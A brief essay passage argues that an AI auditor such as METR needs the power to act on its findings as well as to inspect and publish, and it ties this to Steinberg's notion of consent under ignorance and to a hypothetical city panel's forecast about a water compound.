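An auditor who finds a serious problem must also be able to act on it. The powers Anthropic has announced for METR let it inspect and publish, so someone else would have to act on a warning. Steinberg's idea that institutions can support consent under ignorance depends on protections that work in practice. In the panel's case, an auditor would have to be able to tell the panel that the evidence for the forecast is too weak, and the city would then have to be able to keep the compound out of the water.
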